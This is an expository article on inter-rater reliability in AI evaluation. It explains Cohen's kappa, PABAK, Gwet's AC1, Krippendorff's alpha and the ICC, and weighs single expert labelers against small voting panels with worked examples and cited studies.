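# Inter-rater reliability and the design of labeler panels in AI evaluation

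## How agreement between labelers is measured

Inter-rater reliability is how closely people agree when they judge the same items independently. Psychologists and medical researchers developed most of the statistics for measuring it, for use with diagnoses, scans and test answers. In AI evaluation, the items are usually a model's replies to prompts, and the people judging them are labelers, whom many papers call raters or annotators. Developers often rely on these labels when they claim that a new model gives fewer dangerous answers than the old one, or that an automated judge can stand in for people. If a second labeler would have labeled the same replies differently, the claim depends partly on who did the labeling.

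Suppose two labelers, A and B, each mark the same 100 chatbot replies safe or unsafe without seeing the other's answers. They give the same label to 80 of the replies, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. This figure is hard to interpret because two people can agree often without reading anything. If A and B both mark almost every reply safe out of habit, they will agree on almost all of them.

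### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960. Chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement A and B would reach if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but scattered those labels over the replies at random. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was attainable beyond chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the labelers agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. Here are two ways A and B might have reached their 80%.

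| | Balanced set | Rare-label set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 40 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 40 | 75 |
| Only A says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Only B says unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced set, each labeler marks 50 replies unsafe and 50 safe. If they assigned these labels at random, both would mark a given reply "unsafe" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and "safe" with the same probability, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. In the rare-label set, each labeler marks only 15 replies unsafe. The two probabilities are then 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so p_e is 0.745 and kappa is 0.055/0.255 = 0.22.

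### Why kappa falls when one label is rare

Most safety evaluations are more like the rare-label set. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as safety labelers, describes imbalanced labels as common in the field and warns that they can lower kappa even when judges often agree.

The lowest agreement two raters could have had helps explain why kappa drops. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that two raters who each use a label 15% of the time can disagree on at most 30% of items, so they must agree on at least 70%. If each uses the label 90% of the time, the minimum is 80%, so a pair with 80% agreement would be disagreeing as often as possible.

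The labelers also agree much less often on unsafe replies in the rare-label set. In the balanced set, A marks 50 replies unsafe and B agrees on 40 of them. In the rare-label set, A marks 15 unsafe and B agrees on only 5, so the labels are much less useful for identifying dangerous replies. The 80% overall agreement does not show this because almost all of it is easy agreement on harmless replies. Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein recommended in 1990 that researchers report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately, which makes this difference visible.

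The statistician Kilem Gwet made a serious and detailed argument for the other side in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet modelled two raters with a fixed accuracy and varied only how common the trait was. Suppose two labelers are each right 85% of the time, on safe and unsafe replies alike, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 74.5% of replies no matter how many are unsafe. But by Gwet's formula their kappa is 0.49 if half the replies are unsafe and 0.15 if 5% are, even though the labelers are equally accurate in both cases. Gwet also gives a case in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet Scott's pi, which differs from kappa in pooling the two raters' rates before computing chance agreement, is −0.03. Feinstein and Cicchetti had called such results a paradox.

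Both sides have the arithmetic right but disagree about what kappa is for. Kappa is a misleading measure of the labelers' skill because it changes with the mix of items, but it measures rather well how far the labels pick out the unsafe replies in a particular set. If 100 of 2,000 replies are unsafe, a labeler with 85% accuracy on both safe and unsafe replies flags 85 correctly and 285 wrongly, and a low kappa describes those labels fairly. A kappa from a test set stocked with harmful prompts is therefore not comparable with one from ordinary traffic, where harmful replies are scarce.

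Kappa can also be higher for a pair of raters who differ more in strictness, even when raw agreement is the same. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two pairs of raters who agree on 60% of items. In one pair, the raters say "yes" to 60 and 70 items out of 100, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they say "yes" to 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. Kappa is higher for the second pair because differing rates lower the agreement expected by chance. Pairing a strict labeler with a lenient one is common in safety work, and kappa alone does not reveal the difference, so readers also need each labeler's rate of "yes" answers.

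### The adjusted kappa and Gwet's AC1

Two alternatives have become popular with researchers whose labels are lopsided. Both keep the form of kappa and replace p_e.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Ted Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993, sets chance agreement at 1/k, where k is the number of categories. This assumes that someone who guessed would choose every label equally often. With two labels, the formula reduces to 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.60 for both the balanced set and the rare-label set. One objection is that the formula ignores how often each label occurs, so it only puts raw agreement on a different scale. Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* argues that a fixed 0.5 can also exceed the chance agreement the data suggest, which makes the coefficient too low.

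For his own coefficient, AC1, Gwet assumes that labelers classify most items with certainty and guess on the few hard ones. He counts an agreement as chance agreement only if at least one of the two labelers guessed. Guesses can't be observed, so he estimates the probability of a guess as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average rate of one label, and assumes that a guess leads to a match half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 2π(1 − π). In the rare-label set, π is 0.15, the estimated probability of a guess is 0.51, chance agreement is 0.255, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255)/(1 − 0.255) = 0.73. In the balanced set, AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa.

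The rarer label therefore yields the higher AC1, which is Vach and Gerke's main complaint. They point out that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same rate would *disagree*. In the rare-label set, this probability is 0.255, and the probability that they would agree is 0.745. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given p_o it rises as the labels become more lopsided. In their example of two raters who each have a rate of 90% and disagree as often as possible, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. They leave open whether AC1 might have a separate role, with its own scale.

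The estimate of guessing is also unreliable when labels split evenly, because the formula then puts the probability of a guess at 1. If an evaluator deliberately mixes harmful and harmless prompts half and half, careful labelers will produce an even split, so an even split is poor evidence that anybody guessed.

*BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, shows how much agreement coefficients can differ on the same data. Two raters each approved 95.0% of the question-answer pairs they checked. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance. Kappa was −0.011, PABAK 0.808 and AC1 0.894. Two raters who approved 95% of the pairs at random, without reading them, would be expected to get about the same three scores. The paper reports all these figures and rightly does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. The dataset includes only pairs that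 both raters approved, so the disagreements reduced its size but did not add doubtful items.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that checks whether a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse) produced instructions that would work. Two labelers audited the pipeline, and the team excluded a third labeler from the agreement figures because that person had used different codes. On the stage that infers which instructions must come before which, the two agreed on 83.3% of 18 rows, with a kappa of 0.341 and a PABAK (kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias) of 0.666. Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how few rows anyone judged wrong, and take the PABAK as confirmation that kappa understates the true agreement.

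PABAK is just the 83.3% agreement rescaled, so it provides no independent confirmation. In the only table that fits the published numbers, both labelers accepted 14 rows, both rejected one, and one labeler accepted the remaining three while the other rejected them. If both had rejected one of those three, kappa would have risen to 0.61. Eighteen rows are too few to settle how well the labelers agree, and a confidence interval would have made that obvious.

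The low kappa for the ordering stage may still have been a useful warning. The stage that extracts the instructions had almost the same raw agreement (84.2%) but a higher kappa of 0.650. When the team extended the audit to 63 responses and three labelers, pairwise agreement was 84.4% for extraction and 76.5% for ordering. The later samples differ from the earlier ones, so this is suggestive at most.

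In a much larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. For 27 of those papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms, which gave 908 items with two sets of ratings. The scientists rated significance only for criticisms they thought correct, and evidence only for those they thought at least marginally significant, so each successive rating covers fewer items.

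| Judgment | Items | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? (yes/no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Is it significant? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? (yes/no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues made AC1 their primary measure because the labels were so lopsided. Significance is the judgment on which the scientists agree most by kappa, but least by AC1. For evidence, the kappa implies that the experts would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance, given how often they answered "sufficient". They actually agreed 88.0% of the time, less than two percentage points more. AC1 for the same data is 0.86. The data give little support for the conclusion a reader would draw from AC1 alone, that experts can reliably tell well-supported criticisms from badly supported ones. They are consistent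 with experts agreeing that most criticisms have enough evidence but disagreeing about which ones lack it.

No single coefficient solves the problem of lopsided data, so papers should publish the counts, which let readers compute any of these measures. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, recommends also reporting confidence intervals and analyzing where the disagreements fall.

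### More labelers and other scales

Cohen's kappa handles two labelers and unordered categories. Several other measures extend it.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works with any fixed number of labels per item. For each item, it calculates the share of labeler pairs that agree. If two of three labelers call a reply unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average score over all items is used as p_o, and p_e is calculated from the pooled rate of each category. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Different people can label different items, which suits crowdsourced work.

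Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical on an ordered scale. *Beyond kappa* (1999), a review by Mousumi Banerjee and colleagues, lists it among many later generalisations of kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between labelers and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels in the study were shuffled among the items. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. For plain categories, every mismatch counts as 1. For a severity score from 1 to 5, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha can also handle missing labels, because it uses whatever pairs exist for each item. This flexibility has made it a common choice for large labeling projects, and *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi,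 Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) provides a tool for computing it. Alpha does not solve the problem of rare labels, and for the rare-label set it is 0.22, like kappa.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from the analysis of variance and belongs mainly to numerical ratings. In its basic form it is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between labels of the same item)

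Separating the variance between replies from the variance within them explains the rare-label problem better than any of the kappas do. In both sets of chatbot replies, with unsafe coded as 1 and safe as 0, labels of the same reply have a variance of 0.10. Total variance is 0.25 in the balanced set and 0.1275 in the rare-label set, where most replies are alike. Real differences between replies therefore account for 60% of the variance in the balanced set and 22% in the rare-label set, even though the labelers are equally noisy in both.

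Researchers using an ICC also have to choose whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. If A scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ICC for consistency is 1, because B ranks and spaces the replies exactly as A does. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.77, because B always scores one point higher. Consistency is often enough for researchers who only want to know which of two models scores better, provided that each labeler rates both models, but those who want to know whether a model clears a fixed threshold need absolute agreement. Other versions of the ICC apply to the average of several labelers' scores, which is more reliable than one labeler's score.

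### Where words like "substantial" come from

Most papers interpret kappa using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977: zero or below is poor, up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as a useful guideline. Joseph Fleiss used different cutoffs, calling values above 0.75 excellent and those below 0.40 poor, so a kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but "excellent" on his.

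Kappa depends on how common each label is and how many labels there are, so a fixed cut-off doesn't mean the same thing in studies that differ in either. For example, labelers with 85% accuracy have a kappa of 0.49 ("moderate") when half the replies are unsafe, but 0.15 ("slight") when 5% are.

The 1977 scale's labels are even more doubtful when researchers apply them to another coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of clinicians. The scale would therefore label agreement on the same diagnoses "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that the scale should not be applied to AC1 at all, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives radiologists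 the same advice. Kim and colleagues do apply it to AC1, and so describe agreement on two judgments as "almost perfect" when it would be "fair" and "slight" by kappa.

Researchers also use conventional thresholds to interpret PABAK. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give to Indian users, omits kappa because validators approved nearly everything, then calls its PABAK values "almost perfect". With two labels, a PABAK of 0.81 corresponds to 90.5% raw agreement, which is the rate expected by chance if two validators each approve 95% of items. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal dialogue, treats a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement between its automated judge and people, and requires at least 0.60 for any measure that supports a main claim. These thresholds are also conventions, equivalent to 85% and 80% raw agreement on a yes-or-no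 question, but the second has the merit of excluding measures that fall short from the evidence.

### Agreement with oneself, with other people and with a model

A sentence such as "agreement was 0.8" can refer to three different comparisons, and papers often run them together.

**Self-consistency** is how well a labeler reproduces their own labels on a second pass. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and assign each segment one of seven functions, then repeat the work months later. In all three myths, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Even an expert's interpretive labels for the same text can change over time.

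**Agreement between labelers** compares different people's labels, and most of the statistics above were designed to measure it. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which everyone labels a shared batch, the researchers compute agreement, and the labelers may then divide up the remaining items to save time and money. If they do, most items in the finished dataset have only one person's label. The published agreement figure holds for those items only if everyone keeps labeling as they did in the shared batch, and a result like Shvets's is a reason to check whether they do.

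Claims that a language model can replace human labelers rest on **agreement between a judge model and people**. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of unsafe reasoning in language models, compared two judge models with three people on 80 examples. The kappa between judges and people on whether a text was unsafe was 0.708 for the reasoning of the models being studied and 0.741 for their final responses. The sample was balanced across types of failure, so the figures could well be lower on ordinary traffic.

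Agreement on the same task can differ widely depending on which labelers are compared. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), the Llama model labeled 1,000 texts twice and reached an alpha of 0.99 with itself. Alpha was 0.80 between Llama and a GPT model, and notably lower between the models and crowd workers. The paper suggests that the crowd workers were noisy, but the figures would also fit if the two models shared a habit that people lack.

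A study with a single labeler can measure that person's self-consistency, by asking them to label some items again, and can compare a judge model with them. It cannot measure agreement between labelers, so it cannot show whether the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* could report that its judges did at least that well only because it had three labelers. Even with several labelers, high agreement is informative only if the labels vary enough. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between its automated labels and three experts, against 92.6% among the experts. Kappa among the experts was 0.067 because they marked nearly everything correct, so a program that always answered "correct" might have matched them about as well as the automated labels did.

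Agreement with a single colleague can overstate how reliable the labels are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 answers, a kappa of 0.88, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement. The kappa between that clinician and a second, independent one was only 0.47.

### Reliability and validity

All these measures assess reliability, which is whether labels can be reproduced, and not validity, which is whether they are right. Shankar and Bangdiwala define reliability as a rater's agreement with another rater, and validity as a rater's agreement with an accepted standard of truth. Validity needs some reliability, because labels that nobody can reproduce are of little use as measurements, but reliable labels can still be wrong.

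Wu and colleagues took replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models, that three human labelers had unanimously called successful jailbreaks. Their pipeline checked 51 of these replies that contained multi-step instructions and rejected 26 because the instructions were wrong, irrelevant or in an order that would fail. The pipeline also makes mistakes, and no independent expert settled the disputed cases. It applied a stricter definition of success than the labelers, who may have been right that the model had complied. But anyone who used the unanimous labels to estimate how much dangerous know-how had leaked could have been off by a factor of two.

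Judge models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models scoring legal arguments agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their scores did not follow the human consensus. The judges and the annotators still ranked the three systems under test in the same order, so the judges' shared habit would have undermined a claim about the systems' quality but not one about their ranking. In the medical study, all four judge models were more permissive than the stricter clinician, which could not be detected from their agreement with each other.

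Labelers can agree and still be wrong if the question they answer is flawed. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of several cooperating AI agents, in which a judge model counted any statement that conflicted with the facts as a hallucination. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake had to state the mistake, so the judge counted the report as a hallucination too. Three capable judge models made the same error when scored the same way. The miscounts were also more frequent under one of the conditions being compared, so they biased the result rather than just adding random noise. Having more labelers answer the same question would have raised kappa without removing the bias.

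## The case for one labeler

If adding labelers can't fix a badly framed question, a team might do better with one person who understands the question well. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), by Hamel Husain, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" with the final say on quality. Husain is a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations of their AI products. The expert might be a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyzes legal documents.

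The main reason to use one labeler is consistency. Colleagues often disagree about what a good answer is, so if five of them label the outputs, the labels mix five standards. A developer who changes a prompt and sees the pass rate rise can't tell whether the product improved or a more lenient colleague did the labeling that week. One expert also costs less than a panel and avoids stalemates. A panel could also break them by voting, but its votes may not yield a rule that a developer could follow, whereas one expert can explain each decision. An expert can also catch errors that most labelers would miss, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Adding more labelers who would miss the error only makes the wrong label look better supported.

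Husain says that if a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, its product's scope may be too broad. He makes an exception for large organizations that work across several domains or cultures. General-purpose chatbots have about as broad a scope as a product can have, so his advice does not easily apply to their safety evaluations.

Husain's longer guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, has the expert read real or simulated conversations, mark each one pass or fail, and write a critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. Husain starts with about 30 examples and adds more until no new kinds of failure appear. Developers fix the failures the expert finds, then put the critiques into a judge model's prompt and revise the prompt until the judge usually agrees with the expert. At the software company Honeycomb, whose assistant turned plain-English requests into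 database queries, the judge agreed with the expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time after three rounds of revision. About half the examples were failures, so lopsided labels did not inflate that figure.

### The budget argument

There is also a statistical argument for using fewer labels per item. On a fixed budget, a team that buys three labels per item can afford only a third as many items as a team that buys one. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to spend such a budget when a test set is used to identify the better of two binary classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes. They proved that, for a large enough budget, one label per item works better than a majority vote of any size.

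If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three independent labels is right 89.6% of the time. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. If labels have accuracy q, a true gap of ε is measured on average as (2q − 1)ε, which is 0.60ε with single labels and 0.79ε with votes of three. Voting therefore makes the measured gap 1.32 times as large. But for the same number of labels, single labeling covers three times as many items, which cuts random error by a larger factor, √3 or about 1.73. Single labeling keeps this advantage at any accuracy, because votes of three enlarge the gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of a single label, and this factor never exceeds 1.5.

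That calculation gives the intuition, while the proof uses the theory of rare events in large samples. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and single labels were consistently best. They note that several labels per item may be better if the aim is to estimate one classifier's exact accuracy, if new items are expensive, or if label errors tend to favour the worse classifier. They also recommend collecting several labels on a small pilot sample to find out where the instructions are ambiguous.

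Later work supports spreading labels out in some settings. In all 15 budget settings of a simulation in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels evenly over items beat concentrating them, and the difference was significant in 14. The paper warns that this is not a universal rule. The best choice depends on the metric, and dozens of labels per item were needed in some simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026).

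### The stable-ranking study

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested the same trade-off on human judgments of translations. The study used the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems from a 2022 evaluation campaign, counting one human translation in each group as a system. Professional translators marked the type and severity of each error, and a formula turned these marks into a score. Each language pair had 181 source documents. Three translators, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese, rated every system's version of each document.

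The team then drew subsets of these ratings to imitate smaller studies, and measured how often two studies with the same design agreed, which they called the stable ranking probability. Two studies agreed only if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first was in the same order in the second, whether or not the difference was significant there.

Riley and colleagues found that studies with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than those with two ratings for each of n/2. They therefore recommended one rater per item when the budget is fixed. They cautioned that their raters were experienced professionals, that no item had more than three ratings, and that a stable ranking could still be biased.

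Every simulated study had more than one rater. The team had divided the documents into groups, each rated by three people, and every simulation drew on all the groups. The two Chinese groups had no raters in common, so each Chinese simulation needed at least two raters. Each German simulation needed at least three. The study is good evidence for giving each document to one rater, but it did not test giving all the documents to the same rater.

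Its data also suggest that the choice of rater matters. When two German raters each ranked the systems using the documents they had both rated, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Ignoring ties, two raters put about one in six pairs of systems in opposite orders on average. The correlation for Chinese was higher, at 0.85, but some of the gap may come from averaging over more documents, since Chinese raters had about 90 in common and German raters at most 52.

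In the simulations, equal workloads made the German rankings more stable, while concentrating the work on a few raters made the Chinese rankings more stable. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to raters who disagreed about individual documents but agreed about the systems overall. Using one labeler does little harm when raters agree in this way, but a team needs at least two labelers to find out whether they do.

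### Two designs with the same name

"Single-rated" can mean that one person labels every item, or that many people share the items and each item gets one label. Both designs have K = 1, so readers cannot tell them apart if they are given only the number of items and the number of labels per item.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarization systems from 2017 to 2019 and found that only 26 described their design in full. They point out that 100 summaries with three judgments each could have been judged by three people or by 300.

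In their own study, Steen and Markert had 60 people rate summaries from four systems and a set of human-written ones, then used the ratings to simulate other designs. For a fixed number of judgments, collecting one per summary gave more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a real difference) than collecting several. But power dropped sharply when only a few people did the judging. The best design for a given number of judgments would give every person a different document, though Steen and Markert consider this unrealistic because recruiting and instructing each person has a fixed cost.

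A compromise is to give each of a few labelers a separate set of items. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, a 2026 medical imaging study, compared an automated observer with human readers, whose time was limited. It planned for four readers with 160 cases each and no overlap, so only one person would read each case.

### The variance of a measured difference

A short derivation shows why the number of labelers matters separately from the number of labels. Suppose the labelers are comparing systems A and B. Each item is a prompt with a reply from each system, and the same person scores both replies. Subtracting B's score from A's removes anything that affects both equally. A strict labeler who scores every reply half a point low does so for both systems, and the half point disappears. The difference that labeler r records on item i is then

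d_ir = δ + u_i + v_r + e_ir

Here δ is the average difference between the systems across all prompts and labelers of the kind under study, which the evaluation is meant to estimate. The term u_i is how much more item i favours A than the average item does, perhaps because the prompt is about chemistry and A is better at that. The term v_r is how much more labeler r favours A than the average labeler does, perhaps because A writes short replies and this person likes them. The term e_ir covers everything else, including lapses of attention.

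With N items, K labels per item and R labelers who do equal shares of the work, the result is the average of NK differences. Each u_i occurs in K of them, so the average includes the mean of N item effects. Each v_r occurs in NK/R of them, so it also includes the mean of R labeler effects. Each e_ir occurs once. If the effects are independent, their variances add:

variance of the measured difference = item variance/N + labeler-by-system variance/R + residual variance/(NK)

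The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra items reduce the first and third terms, but only extra labelers reduce the second. With one labeler, every difference includes the same v_r, so as the number of items grows, the estimate converges to δ + v_r instead of δ.

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.40 for items, 0.08 for labeler-by-system differences and 0.60 for the residual.

| Design | Total labels | Standard error | Share of variance from labelers' tastes |
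|---|---|---|---|
| One person labels 300 items | 300 | 0.090 | 79% |
| 3 people share 300 items, one label each | 300 | 0.062 | 55% |
| 30 people share 300 items, one label each | 300 | 0.044 | 11% |
| 3 people all label the same 100 items | 300 | 0.070 | 43% |
| 3 people all label the same 300 items | 900 | 0.055 | 70% |

This example supports the budget argument. With 300 labels, three people who split 300 items between them get a standard error of 0.062, compared with 0.070 if they all label the same 100. But if one person labels all 300 items, the standard error is 0.090, even though each item still has one label. Labeling ten times as many items would hardly help, because the standard error with that one person cannot fall below 0.08. Five people splitting the 300 items would reach 0.055, the same as three people who each label all 300, with a third as many labels.

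An analysis that left out the labeler term would give the one-person study a standard error of 0.042, less than half the true figure. Any difference above about 0.08 would then count as significant. If the systems were equally good on average across labelers, one person's taste and ordinary noise would produce a difference that large in about 37% of studies, not the intended 5%. In Steen and Markert's simulations, when three people judged all 100 documents, standard tests that ignored who made each judgment also found a difference between equally good systems about 40% of the time.

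The 0.08 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) used several large sets of human ratings to estimate how much individual labelers differ in their response to a change of model. It put the standard deviation at 0.04 in a low-variance scenario and 0.11 in a high-variance one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its item and residual figures are smaller than those in the example, so the labeler term matters more. In the high-variance scenario, 300 items would give a standard error of about 0.11 with one labeler and 0.03 with 30.

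The formula also shows that only part of Husain's consistency argument requires a single labeler. If different people score A and B, a difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality. Having one person label everything prevents this, but so does having the same person score both replies in each pair, even if different pairs go to different people. In the translation study, having one rater score every system's version of a document made the German rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely did. A labeler's strictness still affects the result when a team tests one system against a fixed threshold, which is another reason to use several people.

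Dorner and Hardt's theorem does not support using one person either. In their model, each label comes from a new labeler drawn from the pool, so individual quirks average out as the test set grows. A single labeler's quirks would remain however large the test set became. If that person's mistakes happened to match the worse classifier's often enough, a larger test set would make the wrong choice more likely. The budget argument therefore supports collecting one label per item, but not having the same person label every item.

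### When one labeler is enough

A defender of the single expert can reply that the labeler term should be left out. The term measures how much the result might change with other labelers, and a company that has chosen its expert may not care what other labelers would say. The standard way to handle this choice in radiology is to treat a study's readers either as random, meaning a sample from a wider population, or as fixed, meaning that the conclusions apply only to those readers (Hillis and Schartz, 2018, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*). *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, draws the same distinction for judge models.

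A study can need far fewer cases if it treats its readers as fixed rather than random. Hillis and Schartz used a pilot study of two kinds of heart-and-chest MRI to plan a larger one with an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in accuracy. They needed 126 cases with five readers treated as fixed, and 213 with five treated as random. With three treated as random, even 2,000 cases were not enough. They recommend at least four readers for conclusions about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis for studies that cannot get that many.

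Treating the labeler as fixed makes the 0.042 in the worked example correct, but only for the narrower claim that this expert prefers A to B. That can be the right claim for a product with a single accountable expert. If a law firm's senior partner has to approve every document that a drafting tool produces, the tool has to meet that partner's standard. The narrower claim is not enough for a developer who tells the public that a new model is safer, because the public will not share one person's tastes. A judge model tuned to the expert has the same limitation, because its labels will lean toward the expert's preferences no matter how many replies it labels.

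One labeler is also a sensible choice for finding errors during development, when speed matters more than a precise average. For example, one competent reader can discover that a chatbot gives useless replies to customers with invalid order numbers without estimating how often the average labeler would object. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of the roles experts play in building AI products, describes an "Oracle" who inspects outputs and then changes the prompts or adds documents directly, so that little time passes between noticing a fault and fixing it. In that account, a separate "Evaluator" builds repeatable measurements.

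Drafting a rubric, the written instructions that labelers follow, also suits one person, because somebody has to decide the standard before others can apply it. That person's standard will probably change along the way. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see. Carter noticed something similar at Honeycomb when he read the judge model's critiques and realised he had been inconsistent on some edge cases. Labels from the drafting stage therefore follow several versions of the rubric, and the expert should redo them before anyone uses them to compare systems. A second person should also try the finished rubric on a small sample, since its author will find it hard to notice what the instructions leave out.

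## The case for a small panel that votes

AI evaluations usually have three or five people label each item independently and treat the majority's answer as the correct reference label. The reasoning is that once the rubric is clear, most remaining disagreement comes from mistakes, such as misreading a reply, losing concentration or forgetting part of the instructions. If labelers make these mistakes independently, two out of three will seldom make the same one on the same item, so a majority vote will remove most of them.

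Supporters of small panels can accept the budget argument for single labels. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using simulations built on real datasets. It found that adding items generally helps more than adding labelers when the aim is to test whether a model matches the majority's answer. Voting is worth paying for when the individual labels matter, for instance in a benchmark that other teams will reuse or a test set for judge models. If a fifth of the reference labels on a yes-or-no question are wrong, a perfect system will score about 80% no matter how many items are added.

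### Where three to five labels came from

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the habit of collecting three to five labels per item to research on machine learning, not on its evaluation. They cite *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), who wanted a cheaper source of data for language-processing systems. Snow and colleagues paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label items for five language tasks. Each item received ten labels, and all 21,690 labels together cost about $26.

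The figure closest to "three to five" comes from one of these tasks, in which workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Snow and colleagues averaged the scores of several workers and measured how well the average correlated with experts' scores. On average, it took four workers to match a single expert, but the number ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten were not enough for fear. These panels averaged numerical scores, so the result does not directly concern majority votes. Matching one expert is also a lower standard than producing labels that are nearly always right.

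Snow and colleagues usually needed even fewer labels in their training experiment. They trained a simple program to predict the seven scores from either one expert's labels or the workers' labels. For five of the seven, the program did better with a single worker label per headline than with the expert's labels. They suggested that this was because several workers had contributed to each set of labels, which diluted any one person's bias. If so, using more people can help even when each item gets only one label.

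Another influential paper from 2008, by Victor Sheng and colleagues, also concerned training. It examined when repeated labels would make a trained model more accurate, and it assumed that each item had one correct label, as *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) points out. Neither 2008 paper worked out how many labels an evaluation needs. Three to five may still be sensible for some evaluations, but the justification has to come from how accurate the labelers are and what the labels are for.

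### What more labelers change

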